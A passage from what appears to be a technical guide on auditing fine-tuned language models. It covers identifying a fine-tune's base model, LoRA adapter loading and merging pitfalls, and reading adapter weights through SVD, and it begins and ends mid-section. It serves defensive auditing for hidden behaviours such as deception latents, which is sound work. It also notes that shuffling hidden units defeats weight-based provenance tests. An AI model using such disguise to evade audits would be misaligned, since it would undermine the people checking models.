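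5. If the dictionary fails at any of these points, continue training it on a few million tokens of the fine-tune's activations and measure again, or train a diff-SAE. With a crosscoder, use BatchTopK and apply latent scaling to every latent that appears exclusive to the fine-tune.

6. Establish what an innocent shift looks like. The auditor can train a harmless fine-tune of the same base on a similar subject and discard latents that move just as much there. For those that survive, steer with each one and with a random sample of other shifted latents, at strengths that leave the text coherent. A label such as "deception" deserves attention only if its latent changes the model's behaviour in a way that the random ones do not.

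## How can an auditor find out which model a fine-tune started from?

The checks above all require the auditor to know the base model. Auditors usually find it in the model card, the description that accompanies a model on Hugging Face, which has a field for the parent model. The field is optional, and nobody verifies what uploaders enter.

### Missing and wrong lineage information

Most uploaders don't name a parent model. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026), an audit of licences, found a parent tag on 29.6% of 1.92 million models. *TensorDex* (2026), a paper about storing models more compactly, found lineage information on only 25.8% of the 2.75 million repositories that existed in March 2026. Some of the others hold models trained from scratch, which have no parent, but those are probably a small minority. Popular models are better documented, but 54.3% of the most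 downloaded fifth still lacked lineage metadata, compared with more than 88% of models below the 40th percentile of downloads.

When a card's structured fields don't name the parent model, its text sometimes does. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) tested this on 2,055 derived models with known parents, using cards with the structured fields removed. A program that picked the first model name in the text found the right parent for 54.2% of the models. The right parent appeared somewhere in the text for 54.3%, so cards that name the parent nearly always name it first. Models with known parents are probably better documented than most, and many models have no card. Laufer and colleagues found that a third lack one, while *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* puts the share at more than half.

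It is harder to tell how often a declared parent is wrong. According to *TensorDex*, users frequently copy metadata from other repositories or edit it so that it no longer shows the true lineage, but the paper gives no error rate. A good estimate would need evidence of parentage from outside the model cards.

Even an honest uploader can easily name the wrong parent. Pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of a model often have names that differ only by a suffix such as "-it" or "-Instruct". In a chain of fine-tunes, an uploader may name the well-known model at the root instead of the obscure one that training started from. This could affect many models, since roughly one declared fine-tune in five has a parent that is itself a fine-tune.

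A repository can also change while its name stays the same. Hugging Face gives every version its own hash, but a card that names only the repository doesn't show which version the uploader used. In *Beyond QA Matching*, Zeng, Chen and Wu (2026) tested a method for identifying parent models on 34 public models, but did not record which version of each they had downloaded. No one seems to have measured how often publishers replace weights under an unchanged name. An auditor should at least record the hashes of both models and check whether the base repository changed around the time the fine-tune appeared.

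### A Python fine-tune and the wrong Gemma

*Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, a 2024 project from BlueDot Impact's AI safety course, shows how confusing a pretrained model with its instruct version affects a comparison. The researchers applied released SAEs to two public fine-tunes: MetaMath-Mistral-7B (a mathematics fine-tune of the pretrained Mistral-7B) and a fine-tune of Gemma-2b on Python code. They compared each with the pretrained model of its family, on 256,000 tokens of the text used to train the SAE.

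| Measure | Gemma-2b and Python fine-tune | Mistral-7B and maths fine-tune |
|---|---|---|
| Layer (counting from 0) | 6 | 8 |
| Mean cosine similarity of activations | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Explained variance, pretrained model | 97% | 68% |
| Explained variance, fine-tune | −1,027% | 58% |
| Active latents per token, pretrained to fine-tune | 54 to 85 | 83 to 90 |
| Loss added by the SAE, pretrained to fine-tune | 0.51 to 4.21 | 0.15 to 0.16 |

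The Python model started from the instruction-tuned Gemma-2b, as the researchers point out and as its full name, Gemma-2b-it-finetuned-python-codes, indicates. The measured difference therefore combines the effects of instruction tuning and Python training, which the project did not measure separately. It does not show that Python training changed Gemma far more than mathematics training changed Mistral, and it does not put a useful limit on either effect. A cosine of 0.67 corresponds to an angle of 48°. If instruction tuning alone had turned a typical activation by 45°, Python training could have turned it by anywhere from 3° (continuing in the same direction) to 93° (reversing direction).

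Instruction tuning is the more likely cause. In the 2024 tests described above, a base SAE failed about as badly on the instruct version of Gemma v1, which had no Python fine-tuning. Those tests used a different SAE and different text.

The researchers did not compare the Python fine-tune with the instruct model at the same layer and on the same text. For raw activations, this comparison takes one more run and no new SAE. They could also have applied the pretrained SAE to the instruct model to see how much of the loss of fit was there before the Python training. The Mistral pair cannot serve as a control, because it differs in model, layer, dictionary and subject as well as in the number of training rounds.

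### Finding the parent by weight distance

If the card is silent or doubtful, the weights themselves are the best evidence. The simplest method is to subtract each candidate from the fine-tune and see which leaves the smallest difference. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, average the distance over the $L$ weight matrices of models $u$ and $v$:

$$d(u, v) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\|u_l - v_l\|_2$$

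An auditor needs to distinguish the true parent from its close relatives, such as a grandparent or a sibling (another model trained from the same parent). Let $\Delta W$ be the change from the true parent to the fine-tune, $\Delta W_s$ the change from that parent to a sibling, and $\Delta W_p$ the change from the grandparent to the parent. The squared distances from the fine-tune are then

$$\text{parent: } \|\Delta W\|^2$$

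$$\text{sibling: } \|\Delta W\|^2 + \|\Delta W_s\|^2 - 2\langle \Delta W, \Delta W_s\rangle$$

$$\text{grandparent: } \|\Delta W\|^2 + \|\Delta W_p\|^2 + 2\langle \Delta W, \Delta W_p\rangle$$

Separate training runs usually move the weights in nearly unrelated directions, so the inner products are small and the parent is closest. In the Gemma example, the instruct model should be closer to the Python fine-tune than the pretrained model is, by roughly the size of the instruction tuning. A sibling is closer than the parent only if $2\langle \Delta W, \Delta W_s\rangle$ exceeds $\|\Delta W_s\|^2$, which means the two fine-tunes moved the weights largely in the same direction.

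Horwitz and colleagues tested their method, MoTHer, on more than 500 vision models arranged in family trees. They counted a link as correct only if it joined the right pair in the right direction. Accuracy was 94% for full fine-tunes, 96% to 100% for LoRA fine-tunes, and about 90% within each tree when the two kinds were mixed. For LoRA models, they replaced the distance with the rank of the weight difference. A rank-$r$ LoRA fine-tune differs from its true base by at most rank $r$ in each matrix, but from a sibling by up to the sum of both ranks. When they used the distance instead, accuracy on LoRA models with varying ranks dropped to 78%.

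The distance between two models is the same in both directions, so they needed another signal to decide which was the parent. They used kurtosis, a measure of how common extreme values are. In their experiments, extreme weights became rarer during fine-tuning and more common during pretraining, so the user must know which kind of training took place. The errors among full fine-tunes came from mistaking the child for the parent. An auditor seldom has to work out which is which, since the model under audit is normally the child.

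The method also made one mistake on real models, the official versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. It placed version 1.4 as a child of 1.3 when the two were siblings, presumably because their weights had moved in similar directions during training. In a separate test on three fine-tunes that differed only in random seed, each was still closer to the parent than to its siblings.

Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026) report the most direct evidence on language models in a footnote to *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*. They built 25 family trees from Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, with seven or nine models each, including siblings and grandchildren. Weight distance recovered every parent-child link, if we ignore which model in each pair was the parent. But they fine-tuned every model with LoRA and the same recipe, and every parent was among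 the candidates. On Hugging Face, the parent may be private, deleted or missing from the auditor's list. The nearest candidate is then another relative, and a spanning-tree method such as MoTHer will still label it the parent.

Comparing weights layer by layer can help an auditor identify the base model. LoRA training leaves most of a model frozen, so even after the uploader merges the adapter into the weights, as many do, the embeddings and normalisation weights should be identical to those of the true base, provided the uploader kept the same numerical format. If the pretrained and instruct candidates differ in those weights, an exact match shows which of the two the fine-tune started from. A low-rank difference in the remaining matrices is further evidence. Neither kind of evidence is available for a full fine-tune.

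Downloading every candidate in full soon adds up to a lot of data. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a tool that reads only 100 to 300 megabytes of a 7-billion-parameter model, which is about 15 gigabytes in full. The tool samples the same positions from every model and combines four measures of similarity, including the cosine between sampled weights and how the spread of the weights varies from layer to layer. In a test on 15 public models with well-documented parentage and eight candidate bases, it identified the right parent in all 13 cases where there was one and found no false matches among 107 unrelated pairs.

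That benchmark mostly tests whether the tool can find the right family. When two candidates from one family score within 0.03 of each other, modelDNA reports a tie, which can happen when a fine-tune matches both Mistral-7B v0.1 and v0.3. This is partly because the scoring turns two very high similarities into probabilities that are both close to one. An auditor can therefore use the tool to get a shortlist, then download those models and compare full distances. The tool doesn't use its layer-based measures when the models have different numbers of layers. Its reference database consists of 37 foundation models, so the auditor has to add any instruct versions or community fine-tunes that might be the parent.

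### Statistical tests of independence

A small distance between a fine-tune and a candidate base model is convincing only when compared with the distances to other candidates. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that gives a p-value for a single pair of models. The null hypothesis is that the two models started from separate random initialisations. Models that did so count as independent even if they were trained on the same data, or if one was trained only on the other's outputs.

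The test relies on the arbitrary order of the hidden units in an MLP sublayer. Shuffling the units along with their incoming and outgoing weights doesn't change the output. Unit 7 of one model is therefore no more likely to resemble unit 7 of an unrelated model than any other unit, whereas fine-tuning leaves each unit in its place. Zhu and colleagues match each unit in one model to a similar unit in the other, one to one, and use a rank correlation to measure how well the matching preserves the order. They convert each layer's correlation into a p-value and combine the p-values across layers.

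They ran the test on all 210 pairs among 21 models with the Llama-7B architecture. It identified all 69 related pairs, with p-values too small for the computer to represent. One of the related models, Llemma, had been trained on another 750 billion tokens after Llama 2. The p-values for unrelated pairs were spread out, as expected.

Shuffling the hidden units after fine-tuning defeats both this version and ordinary weight distance. An activation comparison still works once the auditor knows the base, because the shuffle doesn't affect the residual stream. To handle shuffling, Zhu and colleagues built a second test that matches units twice, using two different sets of activations inside the MLP, and checks whether the two matchings agree. Shuffling alters both matchings in the same way, so it doesn't affect their agreement. The second test also works across architectures, and it still worked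 after individual MLP layers were retrained from scratch. Unlike the first, it doesn't guarantee an exact p-value, although its output behaved like one on 141 independent pairs.

Neither version can tell siblings apart, because every member of a family gives a p-value near zero. Zhu and colleagues also acknowledge that their tests do not distinguish a parent from a common ancestor. An auditor can use the tests to confirm or rule out a family before comparing distances. The second test can also show which layers correspond when somebody has removed some. It matched the layers of Llama-3.2-3B to those of Llama-3.1-8B, the model Meta pruned to make it.

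### Tests that use only outputs

Other methods don't need access to the weights. They are less useful to an auditor who can download both models, but they provide a check if somebody has disguised the weights.

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that gives two models the same random prompts and counts how often they predict the same next token. A candidate counts as the parent only if it agrees with the fine-tune significantly more often than every other candidate and every model in a control group does. With 3,000 prompts on two benchmarks of small models, 90 to 95% of the parents the test named were correct, and it found 80 to 90% of the true parents. The candidates were all pretrained models, so these figures do not measure how well the test distinguishes a pretrained model from its instruct version. The test can also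 miss the true parent if the control group contains a model derived from it, because that model can agree with the fine-tune too often for the difference to be significant.

Zeng and colleagues ran a harder test, in which the 19 candidates included siblings, ancestors and descendants. Their method, BReF, makes small edits to the wording of multiple-choice questions and records how the probabilities of the four answers shift. It ranked the documented parent first for all 22 fine-tunes. This is impressive, but with so small a sample, a method with a true success rate of 87% would still get a perfect score about one time in twenty. In the same test, REEF, an older method that compares internal activations, ranked the parent first in only 68% of cases but among the top three in 95%. This suggests that comparing activations identifies a model's family more reliably than its exact parent.

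Ogawa and colleagues tried to identify a model's parent from traces of the training data. A model assigns higher probability to examples it was trained on, and its descendants partly inherit the increase, so the pattern across several datasets should reveal the order of training. Their main method, TRACE-Edge, found the right parent 74% of the time with the actual training examples and 56% with similar examples, compared with 17% or less by chance. It requires a list of all the tasks used in the model family, which an outside auditor rarely has. Weight distance did better on the same family trees without that information.

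### When two candidates remain

An auditor who cannot decide between two close candidates can measure how much the choice matters. Using the wrong base introduces an error equal to the difference between the candidates, which the auditor can compute at the layer and on the text of the planned comparison. If this error is small relative to the difference between the fine-tune and either candidate, the choice probably matters little for large changes, though it could still matter for rare ones. Otherwise, the auditor can run the comparison against both candidates and keep only the findings that appear in both. This conservative rule may discard real effects of fine-tuning, but it removes differences that only one candidate would produce.

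### When no base turns up

If the exact parent is unavailable, the next best reference is its closest available relative, such as the family's original pretrained model. The layers and usually the tokenizer still match, so most of the methods above still run. The measured differences then include the effects of any training between that relative and the missing parent, as in the Gemma example.

If no related model is available, an auditor can compare the fine-tune with an unrelated one. A diff-SAE won't work if the models' activations have different widths, because they can't be subtracted. A crosscoder still works because it has a separate decoder for each model, but the standard design tends to pair a concept that only one model has with an imperfect match in the other. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) describes the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, which addresses this by dividing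 its dictionary into a part for latents that both models share and a part for each model's own latents.

The researchers compared Qwen3-8B with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found a Qwen latent for rhetoric aligned with the Chinese Communist Party. Suppressing it made the model willing to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, and amplifying it produced strongly pro-government statements. The latent appeared in all five runs. A Llama latent for American exceptionalism appeared in four of the five, but suppressing it had no notable effect. In a second pair, they found a latent for refusing copyright requests in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that was absent from DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. A single comparison can produce thousands of candidate latents, and only a small fraction of them may matter for safety.

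Anthropic states that the method does not determine where a feature came from. This matters when auditing a fine-tune such as the DeepSeek model, which DeepSeek built on Qwen3-8B, as the model's name indicates. When the researchers compared it with GPT-OSS-20B, they also found a party-alignment latent in the DeepSeek model. An auditor who had only that result might attribute the latent to DeepSeek's own training, but the researchers had found a similar one in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. DeepSeek's training may have added the behaviour, strengthened it or left it in place, and only a comparison with the exact Qwen checkpoint that DeepSeek started from could distinguish these possibilities.

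An unrelated reference model can hide changes too. Suppose someone fine-tunes a model to refuse copyright requests, and an auditor compares it with GPT-OSS-20B, which already refuses many of them. Because both models refuse, the crosscoder could place the refusal latent in the shared part of the dictionary, and the auditor would miss the one change fine-tuning made. Using several reference models reduces this risk but doesn't reveal which behaviours were present before fine-tuning. Steering can still show that a latent controls some behaviour in the published model, but the auditor can't tell whether fine-tuning introduced that behaviour without the base.

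## What changes when the fine-tune is published as an adapter?

An adapter can't run without a base model, so its publisher has a good reason to name the base. The adapter also contains the weight difference. This can make adapters the easiest fine-tunes to audit, but only if they load the way their publishers trained them.

### The two matrices and the configuration file

The method comes from Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*. Training freezes a weight matrix $W_0$, with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, and learns two smaller matrices beside it: $A$, with $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and $B$, with $d$ rows and $r$ columns. For an input $x$, the layer computes

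$$h = W_0x + \frac{\alpha}{r}BAx \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta W = \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

$A$ reduces the input to $r$ numbers, $B$ expands them into an output, and the constant $\alpha$ scales that output. $A$ starts with random values and $B$ with zeros, so the fine-tune is identical to the base until training begins.

A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, $A$ and $B$ together have $16 \times (4{,}096 + 4{,}096) = 131{,}072$ weights, or 1/128 as many. The Qwen3.5-4B adapter shown in Thinking Machines' *lora adapter* takes up 146 megabytes, while the base model needs about 8 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight.

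PEFT, Hugging Face's library for training and loading adapters, saves the matrices in one file and the settings in another, adapter_config.json. These entries matter most to an auditor:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| `base_model_name_or_path`, `revision` | The base model and, optionally, its version |
| `r`, `lora_alpha` | The rank and $\alpha$ |
| `rank_pattern`, `alpha_pattern` | Exceptions for particular layers |
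| `target_modules` | The matrices that have an $A$ and a $B$ |
| `modules_to_save` | Other parts of the model that training changed and PEFT saved in full |

Hugging Face's *PEFT checkpoint format* requires a file to specify only the target modules and the adapter type. It recommends including the base model and the rank but does not require them.

### Two sets of activations from one loaded model

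PEFT can switch a loaded adapter on and off, so the auditor can run the same tokens through the model with and without it and subtract the activations. Both runs use the same base weights, layers, tokenizer and precision, so if the base is the right one, this meets every requirement for a valid comparison of activations. It also takes little more memory than the base alone.

Activations before the first adapted matrix must be identical in the base and fine-tuned runs, so any difference there points to a loading error. If the activations are identical everywhere, the adapter is probably not active.

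Rounding can remove part of a very weak adapter's effect. Most models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format, and the software may round the base's output before adding the adapter's contribution. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan, 2026) found that this left an adapter acting at 0.4 to 0.5 of its strength in a small development model. Running both passes in 32-bit precision avoids most of this loss but doubles the memory needed for the weights.

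### Loading errors

Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* explains that the loader reads the base's name from the configuration file and fetches that model. If the entry names the pretrained model instead of its instruct version, the matrices still have the right shapes, so the adapter loads without an error. The auditor then measures

$$h(W' + \Delta W) - h(W')$$

where $W'$ is the wrong base. The vendor's chat training is missing from both terms, so it does not swamp the result as it would with a full fine-tune. But the result describes the adapter's effect on a model it was never meant for.

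An ordinary adapter contains none of the base model's frozen weights, so an auditor can't identify the base by weight distance, the best method for a full fine-tune. The auditor can instead attach the adapter to each candidate base and measure how much it lowers the loss on text related to the adapter's apparent purpose. The loss should usually fall most on the true base.

Scaling errors are just as silent. Hugging Face's *LoRA* documents an alternative rule, rsLoRA, which divides $\alpha$ by $\sqrt{r}$ instead of $r$. With $\alpha = 16$ and $r = 64$, the factor is 2 under rsLoRA and 0.25 under the ordinary rule, so the wrong rule changes the adapter's strength eightfold. Hugging Face's guide to converting adapters from other formats suggests omitting `use_rslora` if its meaning is unclear. That is bad advice for an adapter trained with rsLoRA, because PEFT will then apply the ordinary rule.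 Similarly, if `lora_alpha` is missing, PEFT assumes 8, so an adapter trained with $\alpha = 32$ loads at a quarter of its strength.

An auditor who multiplies out $B$ and $A$ can also miss changes stored elsewhere. If the uploader added tokens to the vocabulary, PEFT saves the whole embedding matrix. *Addition of lm_head and embed_tokens layers to the lora adapter*, a Hugging Face forum thread, quotes a warning that shows this. For a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, that matrix has about 614 million numbers, the same as about 4,700 of the rank-16 pairs counted above. A file much larger than its rank and target modules imply probably contains extra weights like these. Saved embeddings are also useful, because the auditor can compare them with those of each candidate base.

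Serving software handles such extras inconsistently. In *Support for Deploying 4-bit Fine-Tuned Model with LoRA on vLLM*, a user reports that vLLM, a widely used serving program, failed to load an adapter containing embedding weights. With an adapter that Sandha and colleagues trained, vLLM skipped 80 of 232 modules without an error, which is harder to notice.

### Variants of LoRA

Several options in PEFT break the simple relation $\Delta W = (\alpha/r)BA$, and some also prevent the off switch from restoring the base.

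| Option | What it does | Effect on the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Trained biases | Changes bias terms as well as $A$ and $B$ | Switching off does not restore the base |
| PiSSA, OLoRA, CorDA | Move part of $W_0$ into $A$ and $B$ before training | Switching off can leave a base with that part missing |
| Layer replication | Repeats some of the base's layers | Switching off leaves the longer stack of layers |
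| DoRA | Also learns a separate magnitude for the weights | $\Delta W$ depends on $W_0$ and need not have low rank |
| Activated LoRA | Acts only from a chosen token sequence onwards | Text without that sequence shows no difference |

If an adapter includes trained biases or uses PiSSA or a related method, the auditor should load a clean copy of the original base for the "off" run. For PiSSA, OLoRA and CorDA, Hugging Face gives the true weight difference as the final product of the two adapter matrices minus their initial product, so the rank of the difference can be up to $2r$. A DoRA adapter has a fixed weight difference, which the auditor can get by merging the adapter into the base in 32-bit precision and subtracting the original base weights.

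Some experimental adapters don't make a fixed change to the base model's weights. The adapter in *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) keeps only the largest few of the $r$ numbers that $A$ produces for each token, so the effective weight change varies from token to token. The two models' activations can still be compared.

### Adapters trained on a 4-bit base

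Many people train adapters with QLoRA, which saves memory by keeping the frozen base in 4-bit form. If $Q(W)$ is the quantized base, training produces the model $Q(W) + \Delta W$. Attaching the adapter to the full-precision base instead gives $W + \Delta W$, which was never evaluated during training. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) points out that such an adapter can learn to compensate for quantization error as well as to do its task. Any such compensation is misplaced on the full-precision base, which has no quantization error.

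This mismatch occurs in published adapters. One example is vuhaian's *qlora_27b_53k_phase1_adapter*, a 217.6-million-parameter adapter for Qwen3.8-27B. According to its card, the base was in the 4-bit NF4 format during training, but the loading code on the same page attaches the adapter to the model without enabling quantization. PEFT's configuration has no general entry for the base's precision, so an auditor has to look for it in the card or in the base's name.

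How much this matters is unclear. In the forum post *Efficiency low after adding the adapter_model.safetensors with base model*, antony-pk reports 95% accuracy at writing database queries on the 4-bit base, but poor answers after merging the adapter into the full-precision one. This is one user's experience, and the merge itself could have caused the problem. *On-the-Fly Adaptation to Quantization* (2025) found that a single adapter shared across bases of 2.5 to 4 bits was much less accurate than adapters trained separately for each. That experiment used RoBERTa-Large, a small older model, and did not include a full-precision base. *EpiLoRA* (2026) reports that using the same base weights for training and generating text removed the largest source of disagreement between the two sets of predictions. Nobody seems to have published a direct test of one QLoRA adapter on both its 4-bit base and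 the full-precision original.

To find out what training changed, the auditor should compare $Q(W)$ with $Q(W) + \Delta W$, using the same 4-bit format as the uploader. If the page's instructions lead users to the full-precision base, comparing $W$ with $W + \Delta W$ is also worthwhile, since those users will run $W + \Delta W$. The auditor should avoid comparing $W$ with $Q(W) + \Delta W$, because that difference also includes the quantization error.

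### Adapters merged before upload

When an uploader publishes only the merged model, subtracting the base weights would recover $\Delta W$ in exact arithmetic. But uploaders usually save the merged weights in bfloat16, which keeps only 8 significant bits. Near a weight of 0.05, neighbouring values are about 0.00024 apart, so a change smaller than about 0.00012 rounds back to the original weight. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (Singh, 2026) reports that, in general, rounding always erases changes smaller than 1/512 of a weight and, for some weights, erases changes of up to 1/256.

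Sandha and colleagues measured the effect on an adapter for Nemotron-3.5, a 120-billion-parameter model from NVIDIA. The adapter's median change to a weight was 1.5% of the gap between neighbouring bfloat16 values. After merging, 2.6% of the adapted weights had changed, and the norm of the update across all adapted matrices had fallen by 66%. The remaining update had a cosine similarity of 0.26 with the trained one, so about 93% of its squared norm lay outside the trained direction. Merging the same adapter into NVIDIA's lower-precision release, which stores the adapted weights in 8 and 4 bits, reduced the norm by 93%.

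The loss also affected behaviour. A second, ordinary adapter trained on the same data scored 63.5 after merging on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, against 63.3 for the base. The first adapter scored 69.1 after merging because its training had applied the rounding at every step, so it learned changes that worked in rounded form.

Both adapters were deliberately tiny. Larger updates survive better. The share of the first adapter's update that survived rose from 7% early in training to 38% at the end, so an adapter trained harder or for longer should lose less. Even so, merging can visibly change the output. *Sol-H3* (2026) describes a video model in which merging an adapter, instead of applying it separately, altered a character's hairstyle and the timing of events in a scene.

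Activation comparisons remain valid for a merged model, because users run the merged weights, rounding included. The weight difference is harder to interpret, because rounding can turn a low-rank update into one of much higher rank. A high-rank difference therefore does not rule out LoRA. If the uploader also published the adapter, its matrices are a better record of what training changed.

Rounding does help auditors identify the base, because it leaves many weights unchanged. In the bfloat16 Nemotron merge, even among the adapted weights, about 97% were identical to the base's. Singh found a weaker version of this pattern in 40 full fine-tunes of SmolVLA, a small robot-control model, that were trained and stored in bfloat16. In the matrices Singh checked, a median of 22% of the weights exactly matched the base, compared with 0.1% for a model trained from scratch.

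### Why a low-rank adapter can change activations in many directions

For a single matrix, the adapter's output $(\alpha/r)BAx$ lies in the span of the $r$ columns of $B$. But the residual stream collects changes from every adapted layer, so together they can span more than $r$ directions. If a rank-4 adapter modifies the attention matrices in every layer of a model, the attention outputs alone could add changes in up to $39 \times 4 = 156$ directions after 39 layers.

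Later layers also respond to the changes made by earlier ones. If the input to a later layer $g$ shifts by a small amount $\delta$, its output shifts by approximately

$$g(x + \delta) - g(x) \approx J_g(x)\,\delta$$

where $J_g(x)$ is the matrix of the layer's derivatives at $x$. This matrix depends on the input. The same $\delta$ can activate one set of MLP units on one token and a different set on another, or make attention copy information from a different place. Even if every $\delta$ points in the same direction, the resulting changes can span many.

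### Can released dictionaries describe these changes?

*Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (Prasanth K, 2026) studied this with SAEs. It trained four adapters for the attention matrices of Gemma-2-9B, at ranks 4, 8, 16 and 32, on 10,000 examples from the Alpaca instruction dataset. It trained a separate diff-SAE for each adapter at each of six layers, 24 in all. It then passed the same activation differences through Gemma Scope dictionaries with 16,384 latents.

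The error measure was the length of the reconstruction error divided by the length of the difference. A dictionary that always returned zero would score 1.0. The diff-SAEs scored 0.34 to 0.65 on new text, but Gemma Scope scored 1.13 to 2.46, worse than always returning zero. Prasanth K concludes that audits that use base-model dictionaries may miss what an adapter does.

The experiment does not support that conclusion, because it gave the Gemma Scope encoder an input unlike anything the encoder had learned to handle. These dictionaries expect complete activations. An encoder has thresholds and bias terms, so encoding a difference is not the same as encoding two activations and subtracting:

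$$f(h^{\text{ft}} - h^{\text{base}}) \neq f(h^{\text{ft}}) - f(h^{\text{base}})$$

Gemma Scope's error was largest at layer 5, where the differences were smallest. A constant offset from the bias terms would produce that pattern whether or not the dictionary contained suitable directions.

The geometric evidence is also weak. On average, the closest Gemma Scope direction to a diff-SAE direction had a cosine similarity of 0.071, while the closest of 16,384 random directions in this space would have a cosine of about 0.067. Prasanth K instead treats zero as the level expected by chance. The average angle between the 256 main directions of each dictionary was 74°, compared with about 77° for two random sets of that size. Figures this close to chance could mean that the adapters use new directions, or that many of the diff-SAE latents learned very little from about a million tokens. Comparing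 two SAEs trained on the base model would help to distinguish these explanations, but the study doesn't do this. It also used only one dataset and one random seed, and the adapted models gave the same answers as the base on its test prompts.

The diff-SAE result is more useful because it suggests that a dictionary trained on an adapter's activation differences can reconstruct much of them. These differences are easy to collect by running the model with the adapter off and then on. To test a released dictionary fairly, an auditor should encode the activations from the two runs separately, subtract one reconstruction from the other, and compare the result with the actual difference. Galichin and colleagues encoded complete activations when they computed the explained ratio for chat models. No comparable figure seems to exist for LoRA adapters.

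## How can an adapter's weights be read without running the model?

Reading an adapter's weights needs no input text, but the file stores the weight difference as two matrices, and many pairs of matrices give the same difference.

### Many files, one update

For any invertible $r \times r$ matrix $G$,

$$(BG)(G^{-1}A) = BA$$

so an adapter with the matrices $BG$ and $G^{-1}A$ changes the model in exactly the same way as one with $B$ and $A$. Here is an example with two inputs, two outputs and rank 2, leaving out the scale $\alpha/r$:

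$$B = \begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad A = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix},\quad BA = \begin{pmatrix}3&3\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

Choosing $G = \begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$ gives

$$BG = \begin{pmatrix}6&3\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\quad G^{-1}A = \begin{pmatrix}0&2\\1&-3\end{pmatrix},\quad (BG)(G^{-1}A) = \begin{pmatrix}3&3\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

Six of the eight stored numbers have changed, but the update is the same. If $G$ reverses every sign, the two files have a cosine similarity of −1, so comparing the stored numbers directly would make two adapters with the same update look like exact opposites.

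### A canonical form

The singular value decomposition (SVD) avoids this problem by describing the product instead of its factors:

$$\Delta W = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^\top$$

The singular values $\sigma_i$ are non-negative and sorted from largest to smallest. The left vectors $u_i$ have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. The same is true of the right vectors $v_i$.

Multiplying out $B$ and $A$ first would create a matrix with millions of entries. Han, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *W2T*, get the same result from the small matrices. They use the QR decomposition, which splits a matrix into perpendicular columns of length 1 ($Q$) and a small triangular matrix ($R$):

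1. Decompose $B = Q_B R_B$ and $A^\top = Q_A R_A$.
2. Multiply the small parts to get $M = R_B R_A^\top$, which has only $r$ rows and $r$ columns.
3. Compute the SVD of the small matrix, $M = \hat{U}\Sigma\hat{V}^\top$.
4. Set $U = Q_B\hat{U}$ and $V = Q_A\hat{V}$. Their columns are the left and right vectors of $\Delta W$.

This works because $\Delta W = Q_B M Q_A^\top$, and multiplying by $Q_B$ and $Q_A$ preserves lengths and angles. In the example, both pairs of matrices lead to

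$$\sigma_1 = 4.24,\quad u_1 = (1, 0),\quad v_1 = (0.71, 0.71)$$

$$\sigma_2 = 1.41,\quad u_2 = (0, 1),\quad v_2 = (0.71, -0.71)$$

Han and colleagues measured a median of 0.779 milliseconds for this procedure and 73.17 for a direct SVD.

The singular vectors are still not fully determined. Reversing the signs of both $u_i$ and $v_i$ leaves their product unchanged, so software needs a fixed sign rule. If two singular values are equal, rotating both pairs of vectors by the same angle also leaves the matrix unchanged, although exact ties should be rare in trained adapters.

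The scale $\alpha/r$ also matters because it multiplies every singular value. *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization* (2026) therefore decomposes the scaled product. *W2T* leaves the scale out, which is harmless in its own collections because each uses a single rank and a single $\alpha$, but public adapters vary in both.

### Size, input direction and output direction

For an input $x$, the adapted matrix adds

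$$\Delta W x = \sum_i \sigma_i\,(v_i \cdot x)\,u_i$$

The right vector $v_i$ is the input direction that produces a response, $u_i$ is the direction of the resulting output, and $\sigma_i$ is the gain between them. In the example, the input (1, 1) produces (6, 0) and the input (1, −1) produces (0, 2). An input perpendicular to all the right vectors produces no response (*Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models*, 2026). A rank-16 adapter on an input of 4,096 numbers therefore responds to at most 16 independent directions.

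The square root of $\sum_i \sigma_i^2$ measures the overall size of the update, and the individual $\sigma_i$ show whether a few directions dominate it. But a large singular value does not guarantee a large effect in use, because the effect also depends on how often real inputs point along $v_i$, which the weights don't show.

### Predicting an adapter's properties with W2T

Han and colleagues used the canonical form to train a network that predicts an adapter's properties from its weights. The network turns each set of $\sigma_i$, $u_i$ and $v_i$ into a token. A small transformer combines the tokens within each adapted matrix and then across matrices.

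They built four collections of rank-8 adapters, all applied to the query and value projections (two of the matrices in an attention sublayer). For the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4, they trained 10,177 adapters on one face each and 11,788 on one bird photograph each. For Llama-3.2-3B, they trained 20,000 on one short text each, labelled with its emotions, and 10,000 on the ARC-Easy science questions with varied learning rates and training lengths. They trained the network on 80% of each collection and tested it on 10%.

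The retrieval experiment used the network trained on ARC-Easy to search 1,296 adapters from four other tasks. The 600 queries were adapters trained on 1 to 256 examples.

The baselines were an MLP, a CNN and a vision transformer, all given the raw matrices, and GLNet, whose layers account for the factorisation ambiguity.

| Task | Measure | Raw-matrix networks | GLNet | W2T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
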